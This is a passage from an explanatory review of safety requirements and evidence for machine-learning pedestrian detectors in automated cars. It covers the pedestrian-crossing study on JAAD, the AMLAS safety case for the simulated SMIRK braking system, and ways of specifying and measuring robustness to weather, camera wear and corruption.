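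Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, go further and fix the form of the requirement itself. Their example is a system that keeps a car in the middle of a motorway lane. The error in the car's estimated sideways position may not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. RQ1.1 has no failure probability. Read literally, one pedestrian missed twice in five images anywhere in the car's lifetime would violate it, and no finite test could rule that out. (Turning a permitted failure rate into a limit on misses also depends on how strongly misses in successive images go together, which is a separate statistical problem.)

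### People who cross somewhere else

To keep the scenario concrete, Gauerhof and colleagues assume that pedestrians cross the road only at the crossing.

A car can enforce a limit in the ODD, for example by measuring how dark it is and turning off self-driving at night, but it can't check in advance the assumption that everyone on the street will walk to the crossing. The assumption is consistent with the requirement for the whole car, which only concerns stopping at crossings. A complete safety case would need another requirement for the rest of the road. Its derivation would differ because there would be no fixed place to measure 50 metres from and no one-metre zone to separate the people it covers from everyone else.

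The group trained on images of real pedestrian behaviour from JAAD, a data set from York University in Toronto (not the University of York in England). *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) describes 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, selected from about 240 hours of driving. Many show people waiting at designated crossings. Others show a man crossing illegally and waving to acknowledge the driver, people walking along the road and looking back for a gap in the traffic, and someone peering out from behind an obstacle before crossing. Because not every clip showed a designated crossing, the researchers recorded whether each one did.

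York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* lists 495 people who cross the street and 191 who don't, among those whose behaviour the annotators described. The opposite assumption, that everyone close to the crossing wants to cross, would also be wrong fairly often, though JAAD can't be used to measure how often because it is a selection of interesting situations.

### What the training data had to contain

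A neural network learns from examples, so Gauerhof and colleagues also wrote requirements for the training data. They grouped these requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then compared JAAD with each requirement.

| Requirements | What the data must contain | The group's finding on JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5 | Roads seen from a vehicle, with the types of crossing found in the UK | Not met: no British locations and no pelican crossings, which have push-button traffic lights |
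| RQ6 | The types of pedestrian who use British crossings | Not met: no people with disabilities, no variety of skin colour or ethnicity, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| RQ7 | Images in the format of the car's own sensors | Met |
| RQ8 | A camera position like that in the car | Met: below the mirror instead of above it |
| RQ9–10 | A sufficient range of surroundings and pedestrians | Partly met: rain, snow and various ages, but no fog and nobody running |
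| RQ11 | A sufficient range of distances, up to the one at which the car decides | Not met: most pedestrians are very close |
| RQ12 | A sufficient range of partly hidden pedestrians | Some examples, to which artificial masking could add |
| RQ13 | The effects of known system failures | Not met: no examples |
| RQ14–15 | Boxes that contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Not established: too little information about the labelling |
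| RQ16 | Correct labels for all pedestrians | Not established, for the same reason |
| RQ17 | Comparable numbers of examples for each relevant class and feature | Not established: no control over what a public data set contains |

Each of these rules follows from one of the requirements for the detector. The rules on box size, for example, come from the 50 cm limit. If an annotator leaves out an outstretched arm, the test may show a position error of less than 50 cm when the real error is larger. If the annotator draws boxes that are far too big, the detector learns to report free space as occupied. The 10% limit is strict for distant people. With the Bosch camera, an adult half a metre wide is about 14 pixels across at 50 metres, so the box can be at most one pixel too wide.

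Five of the requirements, RQ9 to RQ13, contain the word "sufficient" without a number. The researchers suggest deciding what is sufficient by experiment. For example, JAAD shows groups of up to 11 people, and if the detector does worse on groups than on individuals, the developers should add more images of groups. This is a reasonable way to improve a detector, but it means nobody can check the data against these requirements before training.

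Some of the findings are open to question. Gauerhof and colleagues consider RQ7 met because the resolution of the JAAD cameras is compatible with that of the car's camera. But they introduced RQ7 to prevent material differences between the sensors used for training and those in the car, and they named lens distortion as an example. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Are They Going to Cross?*, give fields of view between 100 and 170 degrees for the JAAD cameras, at least twice that of the Bosch camera, so the same person at the same distance looks quite different through them. The finding on RQ9 is too harsh in one respect. Gauerhof and colleagues found no sunset lighting, but Kotseruba and colleagues report a few clips from sunrise and sunset with the sun shining straight into the camera.

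RQ16 could have received a firmer answer. Rasouli and colleagues explain that annotators used the label "people" for groups in which they could hardly tell individuals apart. The data therefore do not contain a correct box for every pedestrian in those groups.

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude, as they had expected, that the JAAD dataset is not enough for a safety case. They think writing the requirements down helped because it revealed gaps in the data and showed what the developers should collect next.

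### The results of 2020

The group trained a small network on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate (LAMR). For all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall it was 29.03%. They also broke the result down by height and by how much of the person was hidden, and repeated the calculation for images with snow:

| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden | Snow, not hidden |
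|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% | 39.30% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% | 13.78% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% | 9.08% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% | 4.44% |
| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% | no result |

These figures come from one experimental network from 2020, so they are weak evidence about detectors in cars today. The pattern is still useful, because the smallest people in the images are by far the hardest to detect, and people at the distance required by RQ1 are even smaller. On the Bosch camera, an adult 1.8 metres tall would be about 49 pixels high at 50 metres, just below the 50-pixel minimum for being counted. People appear smaller on the JAAD cameras, which have a wider view. On the camera that Rasouli and colleagues list for 276 of the clips, the same adult would reach 50 pixels at somewhere between 24 and 36 metres, depending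 on the lens distortion. If the group evaluated the images at full resolution, nearly everyone in the results was much closer than 50 metres.

Rasouli and colleagues' own distance estimates agree with this. People whose behaviour the annotators described, most of whom were crossing, were on average 6 to 20 metres from the car, and bystanders were 20 to 45 metres away.

In the snow images, the LAMR for people 50 to 75 pixels tall was 39.30%, about 7 percentage points lower than in the data as a whole. This does not show that the detector is robust to snow, because the snow was lying on the ground and none was falling between the camera and the pedestrians. The snow clips also show different people in different places, so any difference may come from the scenes. Dark coats against a white street may have made pedestrians easier to detect. Isolating the effect of snow would have required matching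 scenes with and without it.

The result also wasn't better in every group. The LAMR was higher in snow for people 100 to 200 pixels tall (9.08% against 7.96%) and for those 25–75% hidden (19.92% against 16.14%). Gauerhof and colleagues don't report the number of people in each group or a confidence interval, so some of these differences may be chance. They also don't describe how they divided the images between training and testing. If images from one clip were in both sets, the detector was tested on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on, and all the miss rates are too low.

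For RQ2, the group could not tell whether the detector would work throughout its ODD. The images come from five locations, and 287 of the clips are from Kremenchuk, Ukraine. The group did not test RQ3 either, because it had no images from worn or scratched cameras and no validated way to simulate the wear.

### Why LAMR cannot decide RQ1

The 46.78% does not show that the detector failed. It cannot be compared with the 20% that one miss in five seems to allow, because the LAMR is not the miss rate at the car's own threshold. A low enough threshold might bring the miss rate for these people below 20%, but with more false positives, on which the requirements set no limit.

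Even the miss rate at a single threshold can't show whether a detector satisfies RQ1.1, because RQ1.1 concerns each pedestrian over time. Suppose five people stand at a crossing and the camera takes 100 images of them. One detector misses each person in every fifth image. Another detects four of them in every image and never detects the fifth. Both miss 100 out of 500 appearances, a miss rate of 20%. The first detector satisfies RQ1.1, but the second doesn't, because it would let the car drive on if the fifth person were crossing alone.

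The LAMR also contains no distance in metres. Gauerhof and colleagues sorted pedestrians by their height in pixels, which is only a rough guide to distance. The LAMR doesn't measure position either, because the usual matching rule compares the overlap of two boxes in the image. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their stop-sign example, where the sign's reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one but the detection score uses box overlap. They therefore require developers to calculate distances from the images and show that any detection meeting the score's limit is also within 1.2 metres. The 2020 study has no such step, and its results do not mention RQ1.2. The LAMR also includes every sufficiently large pedestrian in the image, whether on the crossing or far down the pavement.

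A test of RQ1 would need recordings of a car approaching crossings, with a second sensor, such as a laser scanner, to measure each person's actual position. The engineers would fix the threshold, select everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, and check the images taken as the car approached the 50-metre mark (at 60 km/h, five images cover 2.8 metres of road). For each person, they would count the misses in those images and measure the position error.

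JAAD could have supplied part of this. Its labels follow each person across an average of 121 images, according to York University, or about four seconds. Gauerhof and colleagues had no software to evaluate such sequences and left RQ1.1 to future work. Even with that software, they could not have shown how the detector performs at 50 metres, because JAAD has no measured positions and most of its pedestrians are too close.

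## What happened when a whole safety case was built on such numbers?

Gauerhof and colleagues could not complete a safety case because the public images they used did not meet their data requirements. The next year, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), also from the University of York, set out a general procedure for building a safety case. Borg and colleagues, a Swedish group from industry and research, then followed the whole procedure for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier. They believe this was the first complete application of AMLAS independent of its inventors, although they invited the inventors to give a workshop.

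### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | What developers do | What the SMIRK group did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which of the car's safety requirements depend on the learned component | Assigned it two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable performance and robustness requirements | Wrote six performance and four robustness requirements |
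| 3. Data | State what the data must contain, then produce separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Generated every image in a driving simulator |
| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it on the internal test data | Trained YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used detector |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that played no part in its development | Had engineers from another company test it on 208,884 images |
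| 6. Deployment | Put the component into the system and test the whole | Ran 38 simulated driving scenarios, then repeated them with random variations |

At each stage, the developers also write part of the safety argument. For SMIRK, the claim that the system will not miss pedestrians rests on the performance and robustness requirements, and test results show whether the detector meets them.

The argument also needs a claim that these are the right requirements. The evidence for this claim is a formal inspection, in which reviewers from the partner organisations read the specification separately and then went through it together. Hawkins and colleagues list expert review and simulation as the two most common ways to check requirements.

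AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the acceptable level of risk has to come from the safety work on the whole car. Hawkins and colleagues think it is important to state this level explicitly, and suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users. SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It includes no acceptable failure rate, so nobody could use it to calculate how many pedestrians the detector is allowed to miss.

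The safety case also assumes that the rest of the car's development complies with ISO 26262. RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes SMIRK's code, states this assumption and says nobody may use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### Where the requirements came from

Most of the ten requirements adapt those for the pedestrian crossing. Work on monitors for neural networks by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) inspired two more. The performance requirements apply once the radar reports an object with a time to collision (TTC) below 4 seconds.

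| Label | Requirement for the detector | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% | An example in AMLAS |
| P2 | Misses at most 7% within 50 metres | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues |
| P3 | Produces at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres | Inspired by Henriksson and colleagues |
| P4 | In 99% of sequences of five images, misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once | Crossing study; the 99% is new |
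| P5 | Reports positions to within 50 cm, up to 80 metres away | Crossing study |
| P6 | Processes at least ten images per second | The group's judgement that faster reactions would hardly shorten the stopping distance |
| R1 | Performs as required in all situations in the operational design domain (ODD) | Crossing study |
| R2 | Identifies pedestrians in any upright pose | An example in AMLAS, which did not exclude people sitting or lying |
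| R3 | Identifies pedestrians irrespective of size | Added after the inspection |
| R4 | Identifies pedestrians irrespective of appearance | Added after the inspection |

The 93% in P1 does appear in AMLAS. In an example performance requirement, Hawkins and colleagues ask for a component that identifies any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". They give no derivation for the figure and say that their examples are only for clarification. Several of those examples come from the crossing requirements, which contain no such number.

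In an early draft, Borg and colleagues gave the AMLAS example as their only reason for the 93% threshold. They later added that they had validated it empirically, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests. Such tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93%, but not that 93% is enough to keep people safe. To show that, the group would have needed an acceptable rate of failed braking and a calculation linking it to the detector's errors.

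The 7% in P2 is 100% minus 93%. If "accuracy" means the share of pedestrians found, P1 already limits misses to 7% within 80 metres. P2 then adds something only if the detector misses nearby people more often than distant ones. This happened in the verification, though it sounds unlikely.

The 4-second limit comes from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested in 2016. Borg and colleagues checked the limit against braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which may explain why most of the requirements end at 80 metres. But the ODD includes people who run at almost 15 km/h. If someone runs towards the car at that speed, the TTC falls below 4 seconds when they are still 94 metres apart. SMIRK could then use the detector at a distance that no performance requirement covers.

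### Eight pedestrians and five shapes

The group generated its images with ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. It took eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue and recorded each in 616 scenarios. The figures crossed the road from either side or moved along it at 1 to 4 metres per second, starting between 10 and 100 metres from a stationary car. For objects that should not trigger braking, the group used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

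| Data set | Pedestrian figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Keeping each figure in a single set made the test harder and more informative, because the network could not pass by memorizing figures from the development data. It also left very little variety in each set. The 202,712 verification images that contained a pedestrian used only three figures.

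Four of the eight figures are men, three are women and one is a child. The group chose these proportions to resemble those of Swedish pedestrian deaths, with a somewhat larger share of women for fairness. But the only child figure was in the verification data, so the network never trained on one.

### The independent verification

Engineers from Infotiv, who had not helped develop the network, ran the verification. They tested the pedestrian detector alone and then together with the anomaly detector, which rejects objects that do not resemble the training data.

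| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| P2: missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| P3: false positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| P4: five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

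The pedestrian detector alone did not meet P3. The group had set the detector's confidence threshold on the development data, where the only shapes were cylinders, and the detector then classified some of the pyramids in the verification data as people. It produced 330 false positives within 80 metres. The anomaly detector rejected every shape and reduced the false positives to 23.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those it was trained on well and others badly. SMIRK cuts out the detected object, stretches it to a standard format and compares the resulting image with its reconstruction. If the average squared difference exceeds 0.004, the system treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake for it.

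This check also rejected people, raising misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. (One results table prints 2,972, but only 2,927 agrees with the number of pedestrians found.) Beyond 50 metres, it added no misses. The group had already turned the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. They attributed this to the small number of close-up images in the training data.

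Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for every false positive removed. That ratio partly reflects the test data, because 97% of the images contained a pedestrian. It would be different on a road where the radar mostly reported signs and animals. Nobody can calculate the ratio for a real road from these data, because the shapes are not a sample of what a car encounters there.

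The group calculated the percentages for P1 by dividing the number of pedestrians found by the number of all images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Of the pedestrians present within 80 metres, the detector alone found 99.9%, and 98.0% remained after the anomaly check. The group's method understates this performance, and if more than 7% of the images had been empty, no detector could have met the requirement.

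The group's counts also do not match its written definition, under which a miss occurs only if there is no box at all. In the results, hits and misses add up to exactly the number of images with a pedestrian, so a pedestrian with a badly fitting box must have counted as a miss as well as a false positive.

The detector alone missed 165 people within 50 metres, the same number as it missed among people whose box touched the edge of the image, so it apparently found everyone else at close range. People at the edge were much harder to find. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the anomaly check raised that to 22%. Borg and colleagues recorded occlusion as a known weakness, but no requirement sets a separate limit for it.

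For P5, the largest position error was 12.8 cm and the median was 1.0 cm. One pixel in SMIRK's camera image covers about 5.5 cm sideways at 50 metres. Errors this small are plausible for sideways position, but hardly plausible for distance along the road, which a single camera does not measure directly.

### One construction worker

The group also calculated results for nine slices of the verification data, including men, women and children. With the anomaly detector added, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 among men and from 74 to 87 among women.

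The "men" here are one construction worker and the "women" are one woman in business clothes, so the result doesn't establish a difference between the sexes. In the internal test data, where the man wore business casual, the anomaly detector raised misses only from 99 to 109 for him and from 91 to 102 for the woman. The most likely explanation is that the construction worker looked too different from the three adults in the training data.

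He accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 added misses, all of them within 50 metres. If each of the three figures appears in about a third of the close-range images, SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of the images showing him. The overall miss rate was 3.2% because SMIRK detected the other two figures much more reliably. P2, as the group wrote it, allows this averaging, so SMIRK passed. It would have failed if P2 had applied the same limit to each figure separately.

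R4 requires the detector to identify pedestrians regardless of their appearance, but it has no threshold for how much worse the result for one pedestrian figure may be. The group could therefore conclude that SMIRK met all its robustness requirements. A limit on misses for each figure, or on the difference between figures, would have drawn attention to the results for the construction worker.

Borg and colleagues did look more closely at one slice, the child, which they called "the most troublesome slice". The child had the most misses overall, but more than nine in ten were beyond 80 metres. Within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent, SMIRK missed the child 249 times, a rate of about 0.8%, and was about ten times as likely to miss the construction worker.

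Beyond 80 metres, where no requirement applied, SMIRK missed the child in 24% of images.

### A limit of 1% or 3%

P4 requires 99% of five-image sequences to contain no more than one miss per pedestrian, so at most 1% may fail. The results use a limit of 3% instead. With the anomaly detector, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences failed, or 2.3%. SMIRK therefore met the 3% limit, but its failure rate was more than double what P4 allows.

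The published article still contains both limits. The 99% limit was already in the early draft by Borg and colleagues, and the article gives no reason for relaxing it. This may be a simple editing mistake, but the verification's conclusion that SMIRK met every requirement holds only for the looser limit.

The pedestrian detector alone would have met either limit, since only 0.13% of its sequences failed. But the group needed the anomaly detector to meet P3, and with it added, SMIRK no longer met P4 as written. SMIRK could not meet both requirements with these two networks and these thresholds.

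### Collisions in the simulated drives

For the last stage, the group tested the complete system in moving traffic scenes with one car and one pedestrian or shape. It varied the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. This gave 2,430 combinations, from which it selected 25. The group also ran 13 scenarios with shapes.

SMIRK started to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a shape. The group repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the settings, and reported that these tests also succeeded. The pedestrian detector needed at most 52 milliseconds per image, well within P6.

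In one of the two collisions, a woman started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11.00 to 3.11 metres per second before hitting her. In the other, a woman ran from 20 metres away straight towards a car travelling at 16.00 metres per second. The car hit her at 15.99 metres per second, or 58 km/h.

According to the results, no time passed in either case between the first radar alarm and the command to brake. The second collision is still hard to explain. At a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car would have slowed to about 3.4 metres per second by the time it reached her, but it had hardly begun to slow down. A slow pedestrian detector can't have caused this, so the radar or the brakes must have been slow, unless the scenario began with less than 20 metres between the car and the pedestrian.

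Both collisions counted as passes, because the tests required SMIRK only to start braking. The group explains that SMIRK should reduce the impact speed if it cannot prevent a collision, but the top requirement does not state by how much. A limit on impact speed would have made the drive with the running woman a failure.

The scenarios also cover less than the group intended. The group wanted every pair of settings to occur at least once, such as each pedestrian figure with each walking direction. But six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can cover at most 25 of them. Only one scenario has a person moving straight towards the car, and it is the one in which the car barely braked before the collision.

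The starting speeds in the results don't fit the plan either, with at least 12 of the 25 outside the planned range. For example, scenario 6 called for 15 to 20 metres per second, but the results give 3.73. In scenario 11, a man runs across the road at right angles, and a car travelling at 5.66 metres per second stays at least 33 metres away from him. The car would need 5.8 seconds to cover that distance, so a system that brakes only when the TTC falls below 4 seconds should not have braked yet. Some rows of the two tables may be mismatched.

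The construction worker appears in four of the scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him every time, including in the four repeats. This is weak evidence against the problem found in the image tests. If the anomaly detector rejected him on one approach in ten, SMIRK would still brake on all eight approaches 43% of the time.

### What the group learned

Borg and colleagues found that members of their project struggled with the idea that a detected pedestrian can be a false positive. After the anomaly check, the 23 remaining false positives within 80 metres were all boxes that fitted a real person badly, so braking could have been right. The group therefore uses "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking by the car, and recommends that companies train their staff in the difference.

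The fit of the boxes also affects which network the developers keep. During training, YOLOv5 normally selects the best version with a score that favours tight boxes, giving 90% of the weight to the COCO average of AP and 10% to AP50. The group used only AP50 because it was easier to explain in a safety case. That choice also suits a system that needs to know whether a pedestrian is there more than it needs an exact outline.

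On real roads, a camera records objects that should not trigger braking, such as bins, signs, shadows and animals, without anyone planning it. In the simulator, nothing appeared unless the group had put it there, and only the clouds moved by themselves. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such negative examples for simulated data remains an open question. The evidence that the system avoids ghost braking is therefore much narrower than the evidence on missed pedestrians, and it covers only simple shapes.

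The radar is a weak point for the same reason. All the pedestrians, including the child, had the same simulated radar reflection, and all the shapes shared an even simpler one. The group acknowledges that more realistic reflections might have changed the results. For example, a child with a weaker reflection might never trigger the pedestrian detector.

The group needed several attempts to build the anomaly detector. At first they gave it the whole camera image, which worked well for large changes such as nightfall or fog. But a pyramid on the road changed the whole image too little for the network to detect it. Cropping the image to the object solved this, but also made the network more sensitive to what a person is wearing.

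The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the group removed most of the information about who had contributed what to the safety case. The group concedes that this weakens the study's validity. In a commercial safety case, an assessor would normally want to know who had checked each piece of evidence.

### Later use of SMIRK

In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson present the system as a tool for research on testing and requirements. Its code, safety case and images are publicly available. The images take up about 185 gigabytes, and the group struggled to find a permanent host for them until AI Sweden, a national centre for artificial intelligence, agreed to store them. AI Sweden now offers them with a later extension as *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*.

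Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) made that extension in *PCICF* to recognise different kinds of pedestrian crossing in video. They found that the original images did not represent inner-city junctions well enough because each shows only one pedestrian, so they combined them into 104 crossing patterns with up to three people coming from each side. Their software follows pedestrians through a real video, turns their movements into a barcode-like pattern, and looks for the closest match among the 104. They tested it on PIE, a collection of street recordings with more than 150 annotated crossing videos, and report that it could classify complex crossings, including some where groups merged or split.

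Their criticism concerns a use that Borg and colleagues excluded from the start, since SMIRK's ODD is a country road with at most one pedestrian. But it shows how much new evidence would be needed to extend SMIRK to towns. Gu and colleagues reused the images but not the braking system, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the safety case.

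## What does a robustness requirement ask for, and how is it measured?

Under SMIRK's requirement R1, the detector must perform as required in all situations in its operational design domain (ODD). Before testers can fail a detector on R1, they must decide which situations to try and how many misses to accept in each. Engineers may also use "robustness" to mean that a detector copes with all the weather and light in the ODD, with a worn or dirty camera, with small or hostile changes to the image, or with all kinds of people.

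A testable requirement for any of these needs a range of variation, a metric, a threshold, and a rule on whether the threshold applies to an average or to the worst case. The figures in this table are invented:

| What varies | Range | Metric and threshold | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the ODD | Fog with visibility down to 150 metres, rain up to 10 mm per hour, street lighting down to 5 lux | Misses at most 3% of people within 50 metres | Limit applies to each condition separately |
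| Camera | Scratches on up to 2% of the lens, tilt of up to 1 degree | Miss rate rises by at most 1 percentage point compared with a new camera | Limit applies to each defect and to listed combinations |
| Small or hostile changes to the image | Brightness changes of up to 20%, printed patterns up to 30 cm across | Loses at most 1% of the people it found in the unchanged image | Average for accidental changes, worst case for hostile ones |
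| People | Heights from 90 cm upwards, all skin tones and clothing, wheelchairs and walking aids | Misses at most 3% of people within 50 metres | Limit applies to every group |

Every row also needs a fixed confidence threshold and a limit on false positives.

An average is reasonable for accidental changes because a car meets them more or less at random. An attacker looks for the one pattern that works, so the average over all patterns is of little use. Averaging over people lets good results for one group offset bad results for another, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker.

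### Corruption benchmarks

Real images of every kind of bad weather are slow to collect, so researchers often take clear images and damage them by computer. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, did this with three image collections, including Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They applied 15 types of "corruption", grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five levels of severity.

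The benchmark has two main scores. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all types and severities:

mPC = (1/15) × Σ over types c of [ (1/5) × Σ over severities s of P(c, s) ]

P(c, s) is the detector's average precision (AP) on images with corruption c at severity s. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this average by the result on undamaged images:

rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

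On the street scenes, a widely used detector called Faster R-CNN had an AP of 36.4% on clean images and an mPC of 12.2%. Its rPC was therefore about 33%, which means it lost two thirds of its performance. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler photographs, the same design kept 60% of its performance. These detectors are now seven years old and the figures are out of date, but the two formulas show what an engineer can and cannot learn from such a score.

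The mPC gives all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity the same weight, however often a car encounters them. It also covers every category of object in the data set, so a detector can improve its score by recognising trucks better in fog, even if it detects pedestrians no better. Because the mPC uses AP, it doesn't give the miss rate at the confidence threshold used in the car.

Michaelis and colleagues forbid developers to train on the 15 corruptions because they want to measure how well a detector handles types of image damage that were absent from its training data. A carmaker whose ODD includes fog has good reason to train on foggy images, and must then test on different ones.

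The range of variation is also hard to define. Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for corruptions that change the pixels more to harm detectors less. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise had a drastic effect even though it alters only a few pixels. A requirement that limits the range to "changes of at most 10% in pixel values" would therefore treat corruptions of very different difficulty as equal.

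### When the relative score favours the worse detector

Two invented detectors run at thresholds that give them the same number of false positives. The table shows the share of pedestrians each one finds:

| | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Night | Mean of fog, rain and night | Relative to clear day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98% | 95% | 93% | 76% | 88% | 90% |
| Detector B | 80% | 79% | 78% | 71% | 76% | 95% |

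Detector B has the better relative score because it already misses many people on a clear day and loses little more when conditions get worse. But in the difficult conditions it misses 24 of every 100 people, twice as many as detector A, and it is worse in every column.

Real detectors can also gain rPC while losing mPC. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks, so that it would rely less on surface texture. On COCO, its mPC fell from 18.2% to 14.1%, but its rPC rose from 50.2% to 65.6% because its performance fell even more on clean photographs than on damaged ones. Training on the original and repainted images together gave the best mPC on all three collections. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC and requires developers to report the clean and relative scores as well.

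The absolute mean can be low even when the miss rate in one condition is high. Detector A would meet a 15% limit on its average miss rate in difficult conditions, although its miss rate at night is 24%.

### Fog, rain and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues also used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street images to which other researchers had added realistic fog. Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 36.4% to 30.2%, 25.1% and 18.7% in three densities of fog, defined by attenuation coefficients β of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. An object at distance d keeps a fraction exp(−βd) of its contrast. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of contrast is left, which is about 600, 300 and 150 metres for the three densities. In the thickest fog, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast. Engineers can therefore state the range of fog in metres of visibility, both in the ODD and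 for the test images.

The effect of rain is harder to measure. Michaelis and colleagues trained the detector on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of real driving images. Its AP was 27.8% in clear weather, 27.6% in rain and 23.6% in snow. The 0.2-point drop in rain may understate the effect, because many of the images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road. The AP of a detector trained on daytime images fell from 30.0% by day to 21.5% at night.

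Newer tests also show large losses in the dark. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested detectors that had been trained only on clear daytime images. Their performance on pedestrians typically fell by less than 15% in fog and snow, by more in rain, and by still more at night. Results for other road users were quite different. Performance on buses, for example, fell by more than half in rain and snow and by more than 75% at night. A single score for all objects would therefore be a poor measure of pedestrian detection. The losses may be larger than they would be in a car whose maker had also trained the detector on bad weather.

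A loss of "less than 15%" can mean that a detector misses almost four times as many pedestrians. If it finds 95% of pedestrians on a clear day and loses 15% of that, it finds 81%, so its miss rate rises from 5% to 19%.

*AegisBench* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast for detectors used on drones to find people in search and rescue. Three detectors lost at most 11% of their recall in rain but all of it in low light. People look different from the air, so the figures don't apply to cars, but the contrast shows why a requirement should set a separate limit for darkness, as some official tests of whole cars do.

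When AP falls in fog, the detector may still draw the right box around a person, but with a confidence score below the threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each weather condition could recover some of these detections. The aim is to keep the expected share of missed objects below a stated limit and to report the resulting false positives. A limit on missed objects fits a safety requirement better than AP does, but the car must recognise the weather correctly to choose the right threshold.

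A shortage of real test images also makes robustness hard to measure. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the Foggy Driving data set has only 101 real images. If each showed one pedestrian and a detector found all 101, the detector's true miss rate in such fog could still be almost 3%, at 95% confidence.

### Worn, dirty and misaligned cameras

A scratch on the lens stays in the same place in every image, unlike rain or snow. If someone is walking towards the car's path at a steady angle from the camera, the scratch may hide them in every image until it is too late to brake. This would barely change the average miss rate over many scenes, because most people appear elsewhere in the image. A requirement for lens wear should therefore limit consecutive misses of the same person as well as the overall miss rate.

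In the crossing study, Gauerhof and colleagues could not test their requirement on component failures because they had no images from worn cameras. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to list what such a requirement should cover. They start from an existing catalogue of thirty factors that can degrade a car's camera, and sort the relevant ones into five groups:

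| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras of one model | Misalignment, impure lens material | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics, loosening by vibration | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt, a camera knocked out of place | 108 |
| Environment | Extreme temperature, low light | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | Distortion by the windscreen, unstable power supply, malicious attacks | 24 |

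Experts give each factor two or three states. A lens, for example, may have no significant scratches, light ones or heavy ones. The engineers then list every combination within a group that can occur. Each combination is a "situation", and the list shows which situations the tests have covered. Shahbeigi and colleagues also rewrite the 2020 crossing requirement in this form, so that the detector must meet it under all conditions in a numbered row of the list. In row 1, for example, the camera has no defect from use.

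The rewritten requirement combines performance and robustness, which were separate requirements for SMIRK. This lets a tester see exactly which camera conditions a claim covers. But the requirement still has no miss rate, so it specifies the range of variation without the threshold.

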